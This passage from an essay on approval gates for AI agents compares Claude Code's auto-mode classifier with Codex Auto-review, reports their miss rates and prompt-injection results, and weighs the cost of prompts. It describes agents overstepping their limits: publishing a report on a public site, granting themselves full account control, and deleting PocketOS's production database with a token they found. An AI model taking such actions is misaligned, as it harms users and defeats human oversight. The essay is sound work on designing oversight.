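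### Which functions survived

The move to screens affected each function differently, and the number of approvals matters as much as the technology.

| Function | After the move to a screen | At a gate used many times a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Can be stronger than on paper, if an independent system identifies the signer and protects the file | Applies fully, because software can repeat the checks at little cost to the approver |
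| Marking intent | Survives, provided that the person knows which act is final | Applies, as long as the button's effect is clear and always the same |
| Protection | Improves against forgery and tampering, but not against pressure or deception | The technical checks apply; an independent witness is practical only for a few actions |
| Deliberation | Unproven, with weak signs of a loss | Applies least, because repetition adds habituation to whatever the screen has already removed |

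Electronic wills and signatures still provide evidence and mark intent, because software can do most of that work. Deliberation has to happen in the approver's mind, and the old ceremonies encouraged it partly by being inconvenient. People can tolerate that inconvenience when they make a will, but the finance manager could not tolerate having to find two witnesses for each of his forty daily payments.

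He could, however, go through something like a ceremony when the company adds a new bank account for a supplier. This happens far less often than a payment, and every later payment to that account depends on it. A video call with a colleague and a check with the supplier would take perhaps twenty minutes, and routine payments to the account would then need much less attention.

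## What is kept and lost when a model does the approving

A programmer whose agent proposes a command every few seconds has even less time for a formal approval step than the finance manager. A second AI model can review the commands instead, and boredom won't make it careless by the fiftieth request. But the model isn't the principal, who may never learn that there was a decision to make.

### How auto mode decides

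In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks:

1. The software applies the deny, ask and allow rules that the user or company has written, leaving out the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
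4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except those that only look something up. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its proposal, and the results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. So the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

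Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request when the explanations and results were included. It caught the most when it was given only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

At launch, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned toward blocking. The second reasoned through the actions the first had flagged. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%.

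The default list of blocked actions is long and includes deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action, though the permission normally covers one action. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

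The user can't lift every block this way. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own prohibitions. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. The thresholds catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the classifier blocks, but they don't stop a harmful action that the classifier wrongly allows on the first attempt.

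### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July, and on 14 August it became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By early October it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team.

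Most new users now have to opt in to approving each command. People who had already chosen a mode keep it unless they agree to switch, and organizations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews its requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and only the approver changes.

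| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most commands and network requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval |
| What it receives | User messages, project instructions and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| When it stops the agent | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | Three denials in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
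| How a person can override it | Name the exact action in a message, or approve a blocked action for a retry | Approve one denied action for one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven, so three reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. In a separate test on invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer denied 90.3%.

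Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well the two products resist prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without an approver, the rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's models and 19.03% for OpenAI's, so the gap between the products comes mostly from the agents. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked without it, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

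### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real work comes from comparing sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate the agent's mistakes from harm the user had ordered.

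The rates of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode are for unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more. Anthropic found a gap between the two at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomized comparison. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users did the same, the manual sessions included more of the work in which severe harm is possible, so they would look worse even if manual approval were just as safe.

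The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 24 sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag 381 manual sessions, including those 24, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the rate is 2.4%, although the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or what share of each mode its systems flagged.

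Still, the result agrees with the study of 1,053 testers. Together, they make it likely that the classifier stops more harm than a typical user does. Neither compares the classifier with a careful approver who has time to check.

In tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of deliberate attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those rates don't apply to an agent's everyday mistakes, which can be harder to recognize because the user often did ask for something similar.

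### What a model can protect against

A model approver can improve protection because it has no delivery waiting on the payment and an impatient director can't pressure it. It can also check facts that a busy person would skip. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public.

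Anthropic describes three agent actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In the third, the agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. A person in a hurry could easily approve the first two because they look like ways to finish the job.

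### Nobody deliberates about the particular action

When the classifier allows an action, no person has thought about it. At launch, the classifier allowed most of these actions without reasoning about them, because it reasoned only in its second stage, which was reserved for flagged actions.

Users could put the attention they save into reviewing plans, which they already reject far more often than single actions. Claude Code somewhat encourages this, because the first option it normally offers under a finished plan is to approve it and continue in auto mode. The plan may therefore be the last thing the user approves before the work is done.

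Users may also spend the time running more agents. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review in the morning, and that review can become routine too.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. These questions aren't requests for permission, but they might make the user notice that a request is ambiguous.

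### The log shows that a policy was applied

If the finance manager clicks "Approve", the log contains his name, while in auto mode it contains the classifier's verdict. Since 15 October, the activity data companies can collect from Claude Code has included this verdict, so an investigator can distinguish it from a decision made by a fixed permission rule. According to Anthropic, the data also includes the built-in rule behind a block if detailed logging is on.

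A model's approval is good evidence that the software applied a policy to the action, but it doesn't show that a person chose the action. The closest human decision is someone's choice of mode or rules, perhaps months earlier.

The classifier leaves the least information when it allows a harmful action, which is when a dispute is most likely. The record names a rule only when an action is blocked, and in most sessions the classifier scores an action's severity without writing an explanation. To reconstruct the decision, a company would need the conversation, the rules and the model version in use at the time. It could then run the classifier again on the same material, which it can't do with a finance manager. Codex's reviewer does return a written rationale, and Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default. A rationale is easier to examine than a score, though it may not give the real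 reason for the verdict.

Since 30 October, Claude Code has prevented users from approving any action in its list of blocked actions that they can't read in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. A user's approval from that list is therefore better evidence than before that the whole command was on the screen.

### The classifier relies on intent that the user marked earlier

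The classifier compares the proposed action with what the user has asked for, so it can only apply an intention the user has already expressed. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access different defenses leave open to agents, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the agent's background instructions, but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's input.

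That is reasonable if the user wrote the instruction and meant it. But a conversation doesn't always show clearly what the user has decided. If a user pastes a supplier's email into a message, the classifier may have trouble telling the supplier's words from the user's.

Ordinary requests are ambiguous too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier counted this as permission for a force push. In other cases it relied on the user's approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

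If a user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session, as Summer Yue's instruction did. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### When the agent and the approver make the same mistake

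An agent and the model that approves its actions can fail together, either because they lack the same fact or because they have the facts and misjudge them in the same way.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fact is missing. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run an ordinary tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but different code inside the tool. In one dangerous task, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, which also replaces a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had asked for.

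With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This result shows the weakness of judging a command by its text. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used another developer's model as the agent, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better or worse.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed environment without network access, then gives the approver a short report of what it did. If the approver blocks the command, Caper undoes the changes. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, harm fell to 6.9%. A stricter approver would not have achieved this. In the researchers' own test software, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report and 1.0% with one.

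Having the facts isn't always enough either. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, the file system that lets an agent see and undo its own changes. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, although a user reviewing the changes at the end might have caught some of it. The agent was judging its own work, and although it could see the damage, it undid nothing in 36 runs, 33 of which ended in harm.

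There is less evidence that agents and approvers misjudge the same facts. If they did, the classifier should miss a larger share of the mistakes agents really make than of the dangerous commands researchers inserted into the tester study. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases and 11% of the inserted commands. But the inserted commands were meant to be obvious, which could also explain the difference, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

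Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish its task may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer doesn't have that incentive, but forged evidence can still fool it. Caper is also limited because a trial run can't undo a payment or an email. It can only block the connection and report the attempt.

### Can a model be an authorized signatory?

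A company's board may authorize a treasurer to sign for payments of up to €50,000, and her signature then binds the company even if no director has seen the invoice. If a user similarly authorizes a classifier to approve an agent's actions, it seems arbitrary to say that the user hasn't approved the actions it allows.

This is a good argument about responsibility, because the user benefits from the arrangement and can fairly bear its risks. Kunsman accepts this responsibility when he uses auto mode himself: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

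The comparison with a treasurer is less convincing as an explanation of how the model got its authority. A board appoints a treasurer deliberately, whereas most new users of Claude Code get auto mode because it is the default. They see a notice the first time, which gives them reason to know how the software works but is easy to dismiss. A company that selects auto mode for its staff, as the healthcare company Garner Health did for all 550 employees, comes closer to making a real appointment.

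The comparison with a signatory holds only for companies that set firm limits, because a treasurer can't work to a limit that her subordinates can raise. Under Anthropic's rules, a company can tell the classifier to block changes to production files, but if it writes this as an ordinary "soft" rule, a developer can override it with a personal exception. Developers can't override deny rules in the company's central settings this way.

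The most important difference is that a human approver considers the payment before the treasurer's signature goes on it. She can call the supplier, and she may have to explain her decision afterwards. Legally, her decision to approve the payment counts as the company's. When a classifier allows the payment, the company has decided only to trust the classifier. It has given standing permission for whatever the classifier allows, which may include payments the company didn't expect.

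A capable model can replace a human approver for catching a leaked password, because the company wants the leak stopped and doesn't care who notices it. But when the right answer depends on what the principal wants, a model isn't an adequate replacement, even if it might consider a payment better than a treasurer would. For example, the manager has to decide whether to send a dismissal letter today, and a model can only estimate the answer from what the manager has already said.

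### What people still approve themselves

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some users also keep other decisions for themselves. Zhou switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, so he can check each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like the agent to act for him when he is communicating with another person, even if the message is safe.

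An ask rule makes this kind of exception reliable, because Claude Code applies it before the classifier and always shows a prompt for a matching action. The invoice for €18,400 needs the same treatment. A classifier like auto mode's would receive the finance manager's instruction, "Pay this week's invoices", and a proposed payment to a known supplier, which would match the instruction. It would not receive the invoice or the fraudster's email, because both reached the agent as tool results. If the payment software requires a person to approve every first payment to a new account, this payment will wait for the finance manager even if the classifier would have allowed it.

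## Matching the gate to the function an action needs

A company that stops every payment for approval will wear out its finance manager, and a company that stops none will eventually pay a fraudster. To decide where gates belong, it can work through each kind of action in five steps:

1. Find out whether anyone can undo the action, and whether a change to the tool would make undoing it easier.
2. Decide which functions the action needs: deliberation, evidence, marking intent or protection.
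3. Cross off any that the circumstances already supply (Fuller's natural formality).
4. Choose a design that supplies the rest.
5. Test whether the design works.

Reversibility comes first because making an action reversible can remove the need for a prompt. "Payments" is too broad a category for this procedure, but "a first payment to a new account" is about right because the procedure's questions have much the same answers each time.

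### Making the action reversible

PocketOS's database, which an agent erased in nine seconds, ran on the hosting service Railway. Anyone who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead sent its command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the interface and now delays deleting backups too.

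Soft deletion hides data but keeps it for a while. Similarly, delayed sending holds messages briefly in an outbox. Staging, the method YoloFS uses, holds the agent's changes until somebody releases them. A company can also release a change gradually, for example by sending a price change to ten customers before the other 10,000. This limits the effect of a mistake but doesn't undo it.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once it has run, because that depends on the tools. They suggest adding functions that cancel actions or compensate for them, making actions reversible by default, and moving irreversible steps later in the job. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but the advice is sound.

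Several recent systems prepare in advance to undo an agent's actions. SagaLLM writes a compensating step for each action when it plans a job, and runs those steps in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions so that a separate agent can reverse them. In both systems, people can check the rollback only after the action has run. POLAR works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so an approver could read "cancel within 24 hours for a €30 fee" before agreeing to a booking.

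Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. Suppose an agent sends a payment and loses its connection before the bank answers. If the software restores the state from before the payment and the agent tries again, the company may pay twice. The agent has to check with the bank before retrying. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems from 2026 and finds that none removes the need for this check.

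An undo button can therefore reverse less than users expect. *Always-On Agents* distinguishes between correcting an agent's memory, reversing a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three abilities. A user who clicks "Undo" may only correct the agent's memory. The design in *Task-State Governance* avoids this confusion by showing which steps a rollback would restore and marking the effects it can't reverse.

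### What people still have to do when there is an undo

Soft deletion gives people time to reconsider, but only if somebody notices the deletion. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file misuse. In the reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed it later and 8% remained unaware. The true share who notice is probably lower, because unnoticed losses are rarely reported.

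The length of the window should depend on how soon someone would notice the data was gone. If a live database disappears, customers complain within minutes, so 48 hours is plenty. An archive of tax records that somebody opens once a year needs a much longer window, or at least a message to its owner when the window starts.

Protection is still necessary because the agent might destroy the means of recovery. Git, for example, keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. YoloFS prevents this by letting only the user make changes permanent. It also records changes that an agent made and then reversed, which would otherwise leave no evidence.

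The approval gate belongs at the permanent step, such as emptying the trash or releasing staged changes, because that decision needs a clear sign of intent. The agent can do the earlier work without interruption.

Keeping deleted data also has a downside. A customer who asks a company to erase her medical history doesn't want it to stay in a recoverable folder for a month. The company should confirm her request carefully and then delete the data permanently.

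### When a prompt pays for itself as a filter

Some actions remain irreversible however the tools work. If the only purpose of a prompt is to catch harmful actions, it is worth having when

p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the approver catches, L is the loss from one harmful action, and c is the cost of a review. The left side is the loss that an average prompt prevents.

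For c, we can use the median of 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for a plain prompt. At €60 an hour, that costs about €0.27. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, so p is 0.1%. Both the wage and p are illustrative. For d, Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If approvers never refuse a harmless action, the break-even loss is:

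- 0.27 ÷ (0.001 × 0.17), or about €1,600, early in the session;
- 0.27 ÷ (0.001 × 0.05), or about €5,400, after 50 prompts.

A prompt for an action that could cost €500 therefore loses money in both cases. The second figure may be too high, since people who click by habit probably take less than 16 seconds. At two seconds a click, the review costs about three cents and the break-even loss falls to roughly €670. But neither figure includes the time it takes to get back to work after an interruption.

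*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking data that software has read from financial documents. Review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that an item is correct before review and r is the chance that it is wrong after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p(1 − d) gives the formula above. In this version, r can also include errors that the reviewer introduces. If reviewed items are wrong as often as unreviewed ones, review isn't worthwhile, however large the loss.

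Wrongful refusals add to the cost. If approvers refuse a share f of harmless actions and each refusal costs W, the condition becomes

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · W

This matters when choosing between screens. People using Hossain and colleagues' ledger caught 75.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 45.0% for the plain prompt, but their median review took 33.2 seconds. At the same wage and the same p, the extra time is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds about €900. People also refused more legitimate requests with the ledger, and if each of those extra refusals costs €5, the threshold rises to about €1,900. Both thresholds depend on people catching the same share of unsafe requests when these are rare as they did in a study where half the requests were unsafe.

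*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related model to choose what share of an agent's actions to review. The model compares the cost of a review with the expected harm from an unreviewed action, which is p · L in the notation above. Under the model, a fifth of actions should be reviewed even when that harm is only about a third of the review cost, because unreviewed errors lead to further errors. When the harm exceeds the cost, every action should be reviewed. But the model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm. If approvers catch only 5% of harmful actions, and errors don't spread, the expected harm has to be 20 times the review cost before review is worthwhile.

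### How one prompt affects the others

The formula treats each prompt separately, but each added prompt can make approvers less attentive to the others. Suppose an approver reviews ten payments, each of which could cost €10,000 if wrong. With p at 0.1% and d at 17%, the ten prompts together prevent an average of €17 in losses and cost €2.70 in approver time.

Suppose the company adds 50 prompts before the payments, for actions that could each cost €10. If repetition lowers d to 5%, the payment prompts prevent only €5 of loss. The new prompts cost nearly €14 in time and €12 in harm that the approver no longer catches, and they prevent less than ten cents of loss themselves. Anthropic's data doesn't prove that repetition caused the whole decline, but even if the effect were much smaller, these 50 prompts would cost more than they save.

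*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rarer, people looked at fewer objects in each image and were less willing to report a target. So p and d aren't independent. If a safer agent halved p and this lowered d from 17% to 10%, the break-even loss would rise from €1,600 to €5,400.

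A second approver may not solve this problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see few positive cases tend to make the same kind of error, so combining their answers doesn't cancel the errors out. Two managers who have each approved a thousand genuine invoices may both miss a false one.

Besides the approver's wage, review has the drawback of delaying any other work that is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts and finds that as the queue grows, a draft has to be riskier to be worth checking, so more drafts pass without review. That may be reasonable for drafts, but an irreversible action should wait for review unless the delay would do more damage than the action.

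### When a gate that catches nothing is worth having

The formula leaves out evidence and intent. Suppose a director has approved every contract an agent prepared this year because all of them were sound. The gate has filtered nothing out, but the company may still want a person to decide whether to commit it to each contract, and the other party may want proof of that decision.

This argument holds only if the director would refuse a bad contract. The company should also check whether something simpler than human approval would do. If it only needs proof of what the agent did, an automatic log is enough.

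### The €18,400 invoice

The order and the correct amount show that the company intends to pay the supplier, but not that it intends to pay into this account. Protection is the most important function here, followed by evidence in case of a dispute with the bank. Deliberation would help only if the finance manager had the facts.

The company can't reverse a settled payment, but it can hold the first payment to any new account until the next morning and have somebody call the supplier on the old number. If, for illustration, one in 50 changed accounts is fraudulent and the call reveals 90% of the frauds, each call prevents an average loss of about €330. A 20-minute call costs €20, so it would still be worthwhile if only one in 800 changed accounts were fraudulent.

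A plain click also passes the break-even test at these odds, even if the finance manager catches only 5% of frauds. It costs €0.27 and prevents about €18 of loss on average. But it isn't the best design available, because it leaves an expected loss of €350, compared with €37 after the call.

After the call, the finance manager should give one approval, valid only for that amount and account number. Later payments to the same account are much safer. If one in 10,000 is fraudulent and he catches 5% of the fraudulent ones, each prompt prevents an average of nine cents of loss and costs 27 cents. For these payments, a standing permission that names the account and sets a monthly limit is better than a prompt each time.

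### Deleting a production database

PocketOS's agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it decided to delete the database. It used an access token it had found on the user's machine, which gave it control of everything in the account. The command identified the storage only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", so an approver would not have known from reading it that this was the live database.

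The first change should be soft deletion for the database and its backups, with someone other than the agent controlling recovery. Railway's tokens can also be limited to a single project or environment, and a token limited to a test environment would have prevented the deletion. Deletions within the test environment would then need no prompt.

Deleting a production database interrupts the service even if the data can be recovered, so the deletion still needs a gate. Such requests should be rare, which helps keep the approver attentive. The software should look up the code and display something like "Delete PocketOS's live customer database", and the approver should type the database's name. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests this kind of screen, built from an action's real effect. With AI models as approvers, the screen largely removed the influence of the agent's justifications, even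 when these remained visible, but people may respond differently.

The permanent deletion after 48 hours needs a separate decision by someone who knows whether the company still needs the data. The company should rely on Railway's log for evidence rather than on the agent's account.

It can also be hard to tell how reversible a deletion is. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the backups as lost. According to Abdelwahab, they only appeared unavailable, and Railway restored all the data. A company should therefore practice restoring its data before it relies on soft deletion.

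### A routine email

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Tell Maria that Tuesday at three works." The user's intent is clear because they chose the recipient and the message, and the sent-mail folder provides enough evidence. If one such email in 100 contains a mistake that costs €20 to sort out, an approval prompt that catches 17% of mistakes prevents about €0.03 of expected loss per email but costs €0.27.

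The agent should send this email without asking, perhaps after a two-minute delay with a "Cancel" button. The software can still protect the user by holding any message that has an attachment or goes to someone outside the conversation, since those are the emails that could reveal a salary list.

Some people will want to approve every email anyway, as Evan Magnussen does at Garner Health, because they don't want an agent to speak for them. The calculation can't show that they are wrong, since their reason has nothing to do with catching errors.

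### Designs and the functions they serve

Most designs perform one or two functions well, so an important action usually needs a combination.

| Design | Deliberation | Evidence | Marking intent | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | Weak, and weaker with repetition | A name and a time | Good if the button's effect is clear | Little |
| Rare prompt that states the consequence | Better, though not reliable | Good if the software saves the screen | Good | Helps to reveal hidden effects |
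| Binding, with approval on a separate device | No direct effect | Strong | Good, for the exact action | Stops altered actions and forged approvals, but not deception |
| Narrow standing permission | Once, in advance | Proves the limits | Good within those limits | Depends on the limits and who checks them |
| Delay with a "Cancel" button | Only if somebody uses the time | None by itself | Catches slips | Allows time for an outside check |
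| Soft deletion or staging | Moves to a later review | Preserves the earlier state | Moves to the permanent step | Good if the agent can't end the window |
| Independent second approver | Adds another person's judgment | Adds a witness | Little | Good if she uses a separate source |
| Model approver | None by a person | Shows that a policy was applied | Relies on what the user said earlier | Good against obvious harm |

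### Testing each function

To test deliberation, a company can insert harmful requests among the real ones and count how many the approvers refuse. The software must never run these harmful requests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar practice at airports, where software projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. This makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

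Over 20 tests with harmful requests, an approver who catches 17% of them will refuse three or four on average, and one who catches 5% will refuse one, so chance could easily hide the difference. With 100 tests, the expected numbers are 17 and five, which are much easier to tell apart. A finance manager who gets one test each working day would need about five months to reach 100, but a team of five tested at the same rate could do it in a month.

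Adding fake harmful requests to a reviewer's queue doesn't necessarily improve the reviewer's judgment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task. In the second experiment, people found more of the targets but were no better at telling them from harmless images, and false alarms almost tripled to about 20%. A company that adds fake requests should therefore also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests.

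A gate meant to produce evidence is easier to test. The company picks a past approval it knows in full, such as a test payment it filmed, and asks someone who wasn't involved to work out from the record alone who gave the approval, what the screen displayed and what the software then did. The company then checks the answers against what happened. If that person can't tell which account number was on the screen, the record needs to include a copy of the screen.

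To check intent, the company can ask approvers what they have just authorized, before the action runs and without letting them look back. A finance manager who answers "an invoice" has not shown that he decided to pay a particular account. Users with standing permissions should get a similar question about an action their rule covers. Asking people how confident they feel is no substitute, because the new interface Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made participants more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

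To test whether a gate protects against attacks, a tester has to act like an attacker. She can change the account number after the approval, try to approve from the agent's own machine, or hide the important detail off-screen. She should also attack the standing permissions, which get less attention. Among the seven works it compares, *Approve What, Exactly?* lists such attacks only for its own design and for AP2, which other researchers tested.

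AWS recommends reviewing approval data regularly for signs of fatigue and adjusting which actions need approval. If approvers miss nearly all the inserted requests, the company should stop counting the gate as a safeguard against mistakes. It may still keep the gate for the record or the decision, but it needs another way to catch harmful actions.
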